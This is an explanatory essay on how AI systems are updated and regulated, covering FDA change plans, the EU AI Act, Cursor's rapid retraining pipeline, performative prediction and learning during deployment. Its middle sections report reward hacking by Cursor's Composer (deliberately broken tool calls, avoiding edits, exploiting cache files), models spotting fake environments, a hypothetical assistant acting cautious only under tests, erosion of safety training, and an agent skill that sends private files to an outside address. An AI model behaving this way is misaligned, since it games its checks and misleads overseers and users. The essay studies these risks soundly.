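The US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medical devices before sale, has dealt with changing AI for longer than most vehicle regulators. In an April 2019 discussion paper, it noted that the AI devices it had authorised until then typically used "locked" algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input and do not change with use. Manufacturers could still develop new versions, but under the ordinary rules they had to submit a new version for review if it could significantly affect the device's safety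 or effectiveness, or if it made a major change to the device's intended use.

Under this rule, a manufacturer that knows how to improve a device's software with new data may leave the old version in hospitals because the change would require another submission. The FDA addresses this problem with the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies for authorisation. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The FDA issued its final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

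A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol describes which data the manufacturer will collect, how it will retrain the model, which tests the result must pass, and how the update will reach users. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change may affect another and what effects they may have in combination.

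The FDA's 2019 paper gave the example of intensive care software that monitors a patient's measurements and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. Suppose the manufacturer's plan allows it to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided the software detects at least as many real emergencies as before. If the manufacturer collects new data, retrains the model as the protocol requires and finds fewer false alarms with no loss of detection, it can release the new version under the existing authorisation.

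Now suppose the retrained model can predict instability 15 minutes before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to tell hospitals this. The improvement may well be valuable, but the plan covered only the detection of present instability. Doctors would use a forecast differently and might start treatment for an emergency that has not happened. The manufacturer has to submit the new claim for review, even if the model came out of the same training run.

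So the number of weights a change alters does not determine whether it needs a new approval from the FDA. A developer may be able to retrain the whole model under the plan but need a new approval to put unchanged weights to a new use. That seems right for a medical device, since nobody can judge a change from a list of altered weights, but it means the check depends mostly on the tests in the protocol.

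A small calculation shows how a loosely written test could let a device deteriorate. Suppose the protocol allows each new version to detect emergencies slightly less often than the version before it, by at most δ. After k updates the plan guarantees only

s_k ≥ s_0 − kδ

where s_0 is the share of emergencies that the original device detected and s_k the share after the latest update. With s_0 = 95% and δ = 1 percentage point, eight updates could each pass and leave the device detecting 87%. If the protocol compares every version with the original device instead, the share can never fall below 94%. Errors of measurement make the problem worse. In a test on 1,000 real emergencies, a device that truly detects 95% of them will typically score anywhere between about 93.6% and 96.4%, so the test cannot reliably detect a loss of one point. Narrowing that range to half a point on either side would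 take about 7,300 emergencies. These numbers are invented, but they show why an assessment of each change on its own is not enough.

The FDA's guidance allows plans for changes that people make and for changes that software makes automatically. The manufacturer must state which it intends, and whether all devices will receive the same change or each may adapt to its own hospital or patients. Continuous learning is therefore possible in principle, but only within limits that the manufacturer can specify and test beforehand. A proposal to let the device learn whatever proves useful would fail, because neither the manufacturer nor the FDA could say which behaviour the FDA was authorising.

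People write the limits for automatic updates under such a plan, and an authority reviews them, but no person needs to look at the particular version that reaches the patient. If that version fails in a way the protocol does not test for, the plan has no step where someone would notice before release. OpenAI's sycophantic update would have passed a protocol based on the release tests the company had in April 2025.

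### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that employers use to rank job applicants. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider, usually the developer, must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. If a system continues to learn in use, Article 43(4) exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and included in the technical documentation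 for the first assessment.

A provider could, for instance, document that its recruitment software will learn each month from recruiters' decisions, within stated limits on accuracy and on differences between groups of applicants. Monthly changes within those limits would need no new assessment. If the provider later offered the software for choosing which employees to dismiss, this new purpose would require a new assessment, even if the provider had not changed the weights.

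Recruitment also shows why the Act has a separate rule on feedback loops. If the software gives low scores to people with career gaps, recruiters will interview fewer of them, and the next round of training will contain little evidence that such people do well. If a system continues to learn, Article 15(4) requires its provider to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against any loop that remains. The provider might interview a random sample of applicants whom the software ranked low. This takes time, but it produces data that the software did not select.

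For many high-risk uses, including recruitment, the provider conducts the Act's assessment itself. After a substantial modification, the provider must repeat and document its own review, and an authority examines it only if it chooses to. The reassessment is a stronger outside check for AI in products that already need an independent examiner, such as many medical devices.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026).

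The Act will also have limited effect on cars, because Article 2(2) exempts AI in vehicles covered by EU type-approval law from most of its provisions. The European Commission must instead take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Those requirements include the provision on feedback loops, which may therefore apply to cars through those rules. The rule on substantial modification is not among them, so vehicle law still determines whether a retrained driving model needs a new approval. The EU's existing rules for driverless vehicles already require evidence that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime, according to the text on EUR-Lex.

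### Forbidding change, reviewing it or bounding it

In all of these systems, the developer is the first to decide whether an update needs outside approval. The systems differ in the limits on that decision and in what happens when an update exceeds those limits.

| System | The developer's first decision | What requires more than that decision |
|---|---|---|
| UN type approval, with Regulation 156 | Whether the update affects an approved system | An update that does may need an extension or a new approval |
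| US federal rules for cars | Whether the vehicle still meets federal standards | Nothing before release, though NHTSA can investigate later |
| FDA device with an authorised plan | Whether the change fits the plan and passes its tests | A significant change outside the plan needs a new submission |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Whether the change is a substantial modification | A substantial modification needs a new assessment, often by the provider itself |

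A rule that forbids all changes to a device in use is the easiest to enforce. An inspector can compare the device's weights with the approved copy and find any difference, without understanding what either version does. The original test results also continue to apply. However, the device cannot adapt to a new hospital or a worn sensor until someone releases a new version, and the rule does not settle how closely anyone has to examine that version.

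Requiring an authority to approve each change gives a second group of people a chance to reject it. This helps most when they have the skill and data to find what the developer missed. Otherwise, their approval is a formality that delays the change. An urgent repair is delayed as long as a risky new feature unless the law provides a faster route for repairs.

With a range approved in advance, the developer avoids the delay and must say what counts as a bad result before it knows how the new version performs. Waymo's board gets the same advantage by setting its targets before each evaluation. But for a retrained neural network, the developer can usually set limits only on what it has thought to measure. Two driving models can have identical collision scores on the same 13,000 scenarios and still treat a stopped school bus differently if no scenario contains one.

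The effects of some changes can be bounded more firmly. An authority could pre-approve a class of repairs that, like Waymo's hotfix, only make a car wait longer in a defined situation, provided the car enforces that limit outside the learned network. The likely harm would be blocked traffic, which the authority could weigh beforehand. The authority would have much less reason to pre-approve a general retraining of the model that predicts other drivers' behavior, even if the developer expected every score to improve.

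## Retraining without a person approving each update

A developer can remove people from the release decision without changing the rest of the pipeline. In automated retraining, software starts the training run, scores the candidate and installs it if the scores are good enough. Training can still happen offline, and each version can stay fixed until the next one replaces it.

### Triggers and gates

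The simplest trigger for retraining is a schedule. Uber ran daily and weekly training jobs in 2020, although an engineer still promoted the resulting model. A pipeline can also start training when enough new data has arrived, or when a measure of performance crosses a threshold, such as the share of pedestrians whose paths self-driving cars predicted badly. A performance trigger responds quickly to real changes on the road, but it doesn't show why the measure changed. If a batch of badly calibrated cameras is the cause, the cameras need fixing, but the pipeline will train the next version on their faulty images.

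An automated gate needs a rule precise enough for software to apply. A typical one releases the candidate if, on every set of tests i,

score_i(candidate) ≥ score_i(current version) − m_i

where m_i is a margin for measurement noise. With no margin, noise alone would reject about half of the candidates that are exactly as good as the current version on a single set of tests, and more than half if there are several sets. With a wide margin, small real losses get through, and they can add up over many updates.

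With an automated gate, nobody investigates why a score changed, whatever the margin. Waymo's engineers did investigate when a candidate had more simulated collisions with pedestrians than its predecessor.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built a pipeline close to this arrangement. SpaceX has since bought the company, as Cursor (2026) announced in August. SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build at the end of November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

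Cursor first tried the method on Tab, a small model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

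0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) suggests that users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

The training method explains why the releases have to be so frequent. Tab learned by a policy gradient, which estimates how to change the weights θ from the actions the model took and the rewards that followed:

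∇J(θ) = average of [R × ∇ log π_θ(action | situation)]

J is the average reward, R is the reward for one action, and π_θ is the probability that the model takes that action in that situation. The estimate is correct only if the actions came from the model whose weights are about to change. After one update, the stored responses belong to an older model. To get new ones, Cursor has to release the update to users, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per round for Tab. A two-day human review would therefore delay the training as well as the release.

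Cursor then applied the method to Composer, a larger model that edits code and runs commands at a user's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (dated 26 March 2026 in *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*, 2026), describes the cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current checkpoint (a saved set of weights), turns their responses into rewards, and adjusts the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint for significant regressions, using its own CursorBench among other tests, and deploys it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, but it is still offline training because each checkpoint stays fixed while people use it.

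Cursor does most of its training in simulation and could do all of it there. But a user is much harder to simulate than a computer, and the model may behave differently with simulated users than with real ones. In the Sequoia Capital interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes work out that it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks to raise its reward. But Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied part of the computing infrastructure, says that a simulator can run 16 or 128 attempts at one task, and a bad attempt wastes only computing time, whereas a real user gets one attempt and has to live with it. Cursor therefore makes a model good in simulation before training it on live responses.

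Jackson and colleagues report these results for Composer 1.5 from an A/B test:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up message | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but it is hard to judge how much they matter without the starting values, the number of users or the margins of error. The first two are also based on how users responded, as the reward is, so they share the weakness of OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update.

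Jackson and colleagues do not say whether a person approves each checkpoint. They write that "if the results are good, we deploy the checkpoint", but "we" could mean an engineer who reads the scores or a script. They also do not define a significant regression or say how many checkpoints the tests have stopped. The cycle can finish several times a day, which suggests, but does not establish, that software makes most of these decisions. Even an engineer who gave final approval would have little time to evaluate a version trained on billions of tokens, beyond checking scores that a script could also check.

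Benchmark scores can mislead. Cursor later helped train Grok 4.5, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that an old copy of Cursor's own code accidentally got into that model's training data. This gave Grok 4.5 an unearned advantage on CursorBench, and Cursor withdrew the scores from the launch. Somebody had to notice the overlap first, because a gate that only compared scores would have treated the advantage as an improvement.

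### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor discarded every training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to send deliberately broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Suppose, for illustration, that success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success. A real attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call gets no penalty because the example never reaches training. Cursor's engineers fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as bad outcomes. If a broken call also scores −1, a real attempt becomes the better choice.

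The other case was harder to recognise because the behaviour is often what users want. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it got no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A good question can save a user from an unwanted change, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. Without intervention, the rate of edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor's staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

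Tab's reward is structured similarly, since showing nothing earns zero and a rejected suggestion loses points. Tab's designers wanted the resulting silence, but a user who asks Composer for a change wants the change, so the same kind of incentive produced a fault there. Whether a learned behaviour counts as reward hacking depends on the product's purpose, which the training software cannot check.

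Avoiding risky edits could also have improved one of the measures in the A/B test, the share of edits that stay in the code. Suppose users ask for 100 edits, of which 80 are easy and stay 90% of the time, and 20 are risky and stay 40% of the time. If the model attempts all of them, 80 stay, or 80%. If it attempts only the easy ones, 72 stay, which is 90% of the edits it made. The rate rises by ten points even though users get less done. There is no evidence that Composer 1.5 got its 2.28% this way, and the effect depends on whether Cursor counts per edit or per request. But a gate that used the per-edit rate would need a separate test for how often the model makes edits.

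### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can learn to exploit any part of the system that collects and scores responses. They argue that it is also harder for the model to get away with. Each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" because real users are trying to get something done, whereas a model that cheats in simulation just gets a higher score.

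Their own two cases give this only partial support. The broken tool calls happened in front of real users, whose annoyance might well have counted against the model, but the pipeline threw those examples away. With the clarifying questions, training on users' responses had produced the behaviour instead of correcting it, and Cursor's staff noticed the falling edit rate. In both cases people then had to work out what had gone wrong and rewrite the reward.

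Cheating is also easier to detect in simulation than the argument implies. To train the later Composer 2.5, Cursor took working software, deleted a feature and had the model rebuild it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside interface. The company found these shortcuts with what it calls agentic monitoring tools, without involving users. So checking how the model earned its score seems to matter more than using real customers in training.

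Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward "truly captures what users want", a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is true, but outsiders can't check whether Composer's reward meets this condition, because Cassano declined to describe the reward signal when his interviewer asked. Users can also penalize only the problems they notice. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so by the time a bug surfaces a week later, more than 30 further checkpoints could have gone out. A security hole might stay in the code for months, and the pipeline would count the edit as a success because nobody removed it.

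The claim would be weaker still for driverless cars, where much of the harm falls on people who aren't customers. A rider in a hurry might give a top rating to a taxi that drove past a stopped school bus, and the Waymo car that did so in Austin on 12 January had no rider.

### What frequent releases do to the odds

A simple calculation shows what the pace of release can do. The percentages are invented. A five-hour cycle that never stops allows 8,760 / 5 = 1,752 releases a year. Suppose 1% of candidates are harmful in some way and the tests catch 90% of those. The expected number of harmful releases is then

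releases per year × 0.01 × 0.10

| | Every five hours | Monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Releases a year | 1,752 | 12 |
| Harmful releases a year | about 1.75 | 0.012 |
| Review at two person-days each | 3,504 person-days | 24 person-days |

With the same tests and the same share of bad candidates, the fast pipeline lets through a harmful version about once every seven months, and the monthly pipeline does so about once every 83 years.

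The comparison depends on how long the harm from a bad release lasts. If it ended when the next version arrived, the fast pipeline would have 1.75 bad releases a year lasting 5 hours each, and the monthly one 0.012 lasting 730 hours each, so both would have a harmful model in use for just under nine hours a year. But each Composer checkpoint builds on the weights of the one before, so a harmful behavior can outlast the version that introduced it. If it lasts until a person notices it a week later, the fast pipeline has a harmful model in use for about 294 hours a year and the monthly one for about two.

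The least certain assumption is that a five-hour update is as likely to be harmful as a monthly one, since it changes the model much less. A monthly candidate might contain the equivalent of 146 five-hour updates. If each of those had an independent 1% chance of introducing a fault, about 77% of monthly candidates would contain at least one, and the monthly pipeline would let through about 0.92 harmful releases a year, not far below 1.75. The truth probably lies between the two calculations, because some faults depend on how much the model learns and others, such as a corrupted data file, can come with any release.

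A two-day human review can't fit into a five-hour update cycle, however many reviewers a company hires. Reviewing every update would take 3,504 person-days a year, which is full-time work for about 16 people at 220 working days each. Many AI companies could afford them, but nothing else in the process takes long enough to give them time for the review. Dzhulgakov describes how Cursor and Fireworks send only the changes in the weights, which may be 20 times smaller than the full model, to computers around the world. This usually takes under a minute, and the servers pause for about 30 seconds to switch versions. Cursor uses the same technology for its live training.

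A developer could slow down to one release a day, which would need only three or four reviewers, but the data would be staler and the learning less efficient. Or people could examine one release in 20 after it has gone out, which is less than a year's work for one person. These reviews would stop almost no individual release, but they could reveal a lasting change such as Composer's declining edit rate.

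As Cursor's models take on longer tasks, users will give feedback less often, and Cassano expects the retraining cycle to lengthen again. But Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions tailored to particular organisations. A hundred such versions, each retrained every five hours, would mean 175,200 releases a year, each with fewer users to notice a fault.

### When a prediction changes what it predicts

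In practice, a released version affects the data that trains the next one, but the calculation so far has treated each update as a separate draw. When nobody approves each update, the developer needs to know whether this loop will stabilize. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which it does.

They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In their example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let D(θ) stand for the data that appears once a model with weights θ is in use. Repeated retraining then means

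θ_next = the weights with the lowest average loss on D(θ_current)

If repeated retraining stops changing the weights, the model is performatively stable, meaning it is the best fit to the data its own use produces.

Whether retraining gets there depends on three numbers. The first is the sensitivity ε, which limits how far the data can move when the weights move by a given distance. The smoothness β limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change when the weights or the data change. The curvature γ is the least steeply the loss bends upward around its lowest point. Retraining is sure to converge if

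ε < γ / β

because each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is less than one. Put less formally, the world must respond weakly enough to the model, and the loss must have a clear enough minimum, for each correction to be smaller than the last.

Perdomo and colleagues show that the limit is exact with an example in which β and γ are equal, so that ε must be below 1. The outcome is always 1 plus e times the prediction, with e in the role of ε. The best new prediction is simply the outcome that the current one produced:

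next = 1 + e × current

| Retraining | e = 0.5 | e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 5.37 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 25.96 |

The sequence settles at 1/(1 − e) = 2 when e = 0.5, but when e = 1.2 each step is larger than the last, so the sequence never settles.

Suppose the number is the extra metres of following distance that a driverless fleet has learned to keep. If other drivers ignored the fleet, the next version would learn from the recordings to keep one extra metre. But other drivers cut in more often when the gap is longer, and from recordings of this the next version learns to leave a further e metres for every extra metre the current version keeps. If e is 0.5, the extra distance levels off at two metres. If e is 1.2, it grows with every release until something outside the formula stops it, perhaps a fixed limit in the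 software or a city's complaint about blocked traffic.

An automated gate could pass all of these releases. Each candidate fits the latest recordings perfectly, and better than the version it replaces, so a test of prediction error shows steady improvement. Anyone who plotted following distance across ten releases would see the problem at once. Software could also detect it, but only if someone had thought to make it track following distance.

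The theory makes assumptions that real traffic wouldn't meet. Perdomo and colleagues assume that a model produces the same data whenever the developer deploys it. Drivers take time to change their habits, so a fleet on a five-hour cycle might receive dozens of updates before the effect of the first one showed. The requirement on curvature also rules out most neural networks, whose loss has many low points. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the framework by making the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its weights. That is more realistic, since other drivers react to what a car does and two different sets of weights can produce identical driving.

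A system that fails the condition can still converge. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that kept retraining a credit-scoring model while applicants adjusted three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to get a better score. The simulation used real financial records and modelled the applicants' reactions. Full retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly, but failed to settle when they reacted strongly. Taking one small gradient step per round also converged at the settings with weaker reactions, even though none of those settings met the theoretical condition for that method.

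For a fleet operator, the inequality is more useful as a warning about what to measure than as a test to run. The operator would first have to find out whether its own cars caused a shift in the data or whether the shift would have happened anyway. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses this problem for data streams in general. A staged release helps because if drivers cut in more often only where the new version operates, the new version is the likely cause.

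### When it pays to make the world easier to predict

A stable model doesn't always have the lowest loss. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With both of their parameters set to 0.2, the coin would land heads 70% of the time if forecasts had no influence. The stable model forecasts 75%, and the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The model with the lowest loss forecasts 83%, but the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower (0.183, compared with 0.188) because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

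Ordinary retraining doesn't pursue this advantage, because it takes the latest data as given and fits the model to it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked what could make a learner start to pursue it. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. For example, a news recommender that tries to predict clicks can raise its accuracy by getting better at predicting or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The paper calls the incentive to drive readers away hidden if the learner doesn't act on it, and describes offline training as a common but "potentially brittle" way to hide it.

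They tested this with two simple problems in which a learner could gain later by influencing its environment now. In one, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes perfectly predictable on the next round. A learner fails the test if it accepts a worse prediction now to make the next round easier.

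The other problem is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but costs a full point in the next. The researchers set the learner to value only the immediate reward, so it should always defect. Regular cooperation would mean that it had begun to act on consequences it was designed to ignore.

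Standard training methods almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, without changing the measure of success. In this method, several learners run side by side, and at intervals the program replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, then randomly varies their settings. Learners in large populations often failed both tests, and shorter intervals between selections made failure more common. The selection step copied learners that happened to have improved their own circumstances, even though no individual learner was planning ahead.

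Looking only one step ahead did not prevent this. Population-based training produced failures even when it selected learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so it is already receiving the benefit when the program scores it. They found a similar effect without a population. Q-learning, a standard method, was also set to ignore the future, yet it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five.

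Context swapping, a proposed remedy, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that makes its environment easier soon moves to another copy, and a different learner benefits, so selection no longer favours that behaviour. Context swapping reduced both problems to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, although with ten learners and selection after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

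The remedy, context swapping, did not work in a more realistic setting, a toy news recommender. In this setting, showing people a topic increased their interest in it, and people who disliked the recommendations used the service less. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and changed both the audience and its interests faster. Once accuracy passed 60%, population-based training also caused more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy. Krueger and colleagues concluded that other remedies were necessary.

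These experiments are small, and the researchers built the possibility of influence into each one, so they show that selection can bring out such behaviour, but not how often it does so in real products. Still, the selection step is similar to ordinary business practice, in which a company tries several versions on users, keeps the one with the best figures and trains the next batch from it. Context swapping for a driverless fleet would mean rotating candidates between cities, so that no version benefits from changes it has caused in local drivers' habits. But the method assumes that the copies of the environment don't affect one another, and one company's customers can't be separated as cleanly as simulated ones.

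Having a person approve each release would not automatically help. Someone who approves whichever version has the highest click rate makes the same selection as the program, only more slowly. The reviewer would have to ask why a version scored well. A simple test would help answer that, whether a person or an automated gate approves the release. The developer can keep a set of recordings from before the release and score each new version on both those and the latest data. A version that has become better at predicting people should do better on both. If it improves only on the latest data, people may have changed to suit the model, and the developer should explain the difference before the next release.

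## Systems that keep learning while in use

In deployment-time learning, a model's weights change while people use it, usually before anyone has tested the result. After the first update, the model in use is no longer the version that passed the release gate, and the test report on file describes the earlier version. Cursor may replace Composer's weights every five hours, but this is not deployment-time learning because each checkpoint stays fixed while people use it.

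The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with CodeBot, a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware and has limited ability to exploit known security flaws. Six months later, both findings may be wrong. CodeBot may have learned exploitation techniques from security researchers who discussed them for good reasons. It may also refuse less often, because many users who argue with a refusal are legitimate professionals, and learning from user satisfaction teaches it to give in. It might even learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions of a safety test and answer them more cautiously than ordinary requests, which would make a new test misleading too.

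Testing more often only partly solves the problem. If CodeBot learns from the test conversations, it may learn to pass the test. The developer can avoid this by copying the weights and testing the copy with learning switched off, but the result applies only to the model as it was when copied. A model that updated every hour would change about 500 times during three weeks of tests.

CodeBot is a thought experiment, and the essay reports no measurements from a model that learned this way. The nearest evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on new data.

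### How new learning can erase safety training

Neural networks tend to lose old abilities when they train on something new, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The gradient-descent formula shows why safety training has no special protection. Let L be the loss on the new data and S the loss on a set of safety examples, which is high when the model answers requests it should refuse. One training step on L changes S by roughly

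ΔS ≈ −η ∇S · ∇L

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and the step also improves safety. If they point in opposing directions, S rises and the model becomes less safe. S is not part of the objective, so the update rule is the same in both cases.

A model can lose its safety training even when the new data is harmless. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that this loss is "a structural property of fine-tuning itself". *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats it as ordinary forgetting, in which an update disturbs weights that safe behaviour depends on. According to *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), Qi and colleagues showed that harmless fine-tuning can compromise safety-trained models, and Fraser and colleagues replicated the result on the Mistral-7B family. Qi and colleagues later traced the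 weakness to the first few tokens of an answer, where safety training has most of its effect and further training can easily undo it.

The order of training also seems to matter. In an experiment with two rounds of training, Ung and colleagues found that models lost more safety when they were trained on a task after safety training rather than before it. Learning during deployment always happens in the worse order, after safety training.

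Replay, a common remedy, mixes stored examples from earlier training into each update, which puts S back into the objective. It protects what those examples cover. A driverless car that learned from months of motorway driving could keep its response to school buses if every update included recordings of them, but someone would have to foresee that this response needed protecting. None of these fine-tuning results shows how quickly a model would forget while learning from live users.

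### One recall, 3,067 versions

Waymo's school-bus recall covered 3,067 vehicles. The cars ran the same software, so a single hotfix could address the fault Waymo had diagnosed. If each car had instead been learning from its own trips since the August release, there would have been 3,067 different sets of weights by October.

If one of those cars passed a stopped bus, engineers would have to work out whether the cause was its original training, what it had learned since, or both. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that this also complicates liability, which usually depends on finding a decision that somebody made. Other cars might pass a bus for different reasons, or might have unlearned the fault.

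Running Waymo's 13,000 collision-avoidance scenarios on every car would take about 40 million runs. Engineers could test a random sample instead. But if they found no sign of the fault in 300 cars, it could still be present in up to 1% of the fleet by the 3/n rule, or about 30 cars, and they wouldn't know which ones. A correction to the weights that worked in one car might fail in another. A rule outside the network, such as "stay still while the stop arm is out", would transfer better, although it would still depend on each car's network to recognise the stop arm.

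The developer could also restore the approved version everywhere. The fleet would then run one known set of weights again, but it would lose everything the cars had learned. Restoring that version would not fix the school-bus fault, which was in it from the start.

If the cars shared what they learned, most of these difficulties would disappear. Each car would send its recordings or weight changes to the developer's computers, which would merge them into one set of weights for the whole fleet, so engineers would have only one version to examine. But a bad update would reach every car at once, leaving no unchanged cars for comparison, and evaluations would go out of date just as quickly. With hourly merges, a fleet that drives two million miles a week would cover only about 12,000 miles on each version.

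In a shared design, the merged weights exist in one place before any car uses them. Holding them there for testing only delays the update, and a developer who does so has returned to offline training with a release gate. So developers have little reason to give up fixed versions in order to learn from a fleet's experience. Learning inside each car makes more sense for things that differ between cars, such as brake wear.

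### A model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) offers a clearer example of what learning during deployment might look like. It introduces SEAL, a method in which a language model produces the material for its own fine-tuning. This material, called a self-edit, can contain new training examples and can also set details such as the size of the training steps.

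SEAL has two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage C and writes a self-edit SE, such as a list of the passage's implications. A standard program then fine-tunes the model on that text:

θ′ = fine-tune(θ, SE)

Here θ stands for the weights before the edit and θ′ for the weights after it. The outer loop teaches the model to write better edits. The researchers ask the altered model questions about the passage without showing it the text, and reward the edits that improve its answers. The model then trains on those edits, so it becomes more likely to write similar ones.

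In the test with passages, the method raised the share of correct answers from 33.5% to 47.0%. The model's own training text worked better than text written by GPT-4.1, a stronger commercial model. The other test used puzzles from ARC, a benchmark in which a solver must infer a rule from a few examples. After training in the outer loop, 29 of 40 self-edits (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before it. With no change to the weights, the model solved none of the puzzles. The test covered only eight puzzles, with five self-edits each, and the researchers had chosen puzzles that this small model could solve with the right settings.

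Of the five decisions introduced at the start, SEAL lets the model make the choice of training data and sometimes part of the training procedure. People still supply the passages and the questions used to score the edits, and *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that the weight-update operation stays fixed. By Shah's distinction, SEAL is closer to self-modification than ordinary gradient descent is, because the model has learned a policy for what to train on.

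The scoring questions are needed only while the model learns to write edits. Afterwards, it can write an edit for a new passage and train on it without any such test. This would make the method useful in a product, but it would also remove the check. Even during training, the reward measures only whether the model learned the current passage. It does not account for knowledge from earlier passages or for refusals. Zweiger and colleagues found that performance on earlier passages declined as the model applied one edit after another.

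### Whether major systems learn this way now

No major language model appears to change its own weights while serving users. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey preprint dated 2 October, write that the weights of deployed models do not automatically change with new interactions or feedback. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a June preprint by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe current models as largely static and attribute this to catastrophic forgetting. They expect that continual learning, if it matures, could let a safe model drift into unsafe behaviour, either because users deliberately feed it bad data or because it accidentally unlearns its safety training.

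These statements are general, and neither paper checks individual products. Companies say little about how often they update their models, so an unannounced exception is possible. Outside language models, the factory controllers that Reynolds described do adjust themselves in use, within limits that engineers set.

### Learning through memory and skills

A system can also learn while its weights stay fixed. Many AI agents, which are programs that let a language model use tools and carry out tasks, save notes about past work, rewrite their own instructions, or store procedures called skills. A skill is usually a text file that the agent can find and follow when a similar task comes up. These changes are also self-modification because they last.

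The preprint *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how learning while in use can go wrong. A user asks a coding agent to write a Git hook (a script that runs automatically when a programmer saves or shares work) that sends local settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard method. Many tasks later, in a new session, someone asks only for the standard hooks. The agent finds the saved skill and writes a script that sends a private settings file to the same address. Without the saved skill, the agent handles the same request safely.

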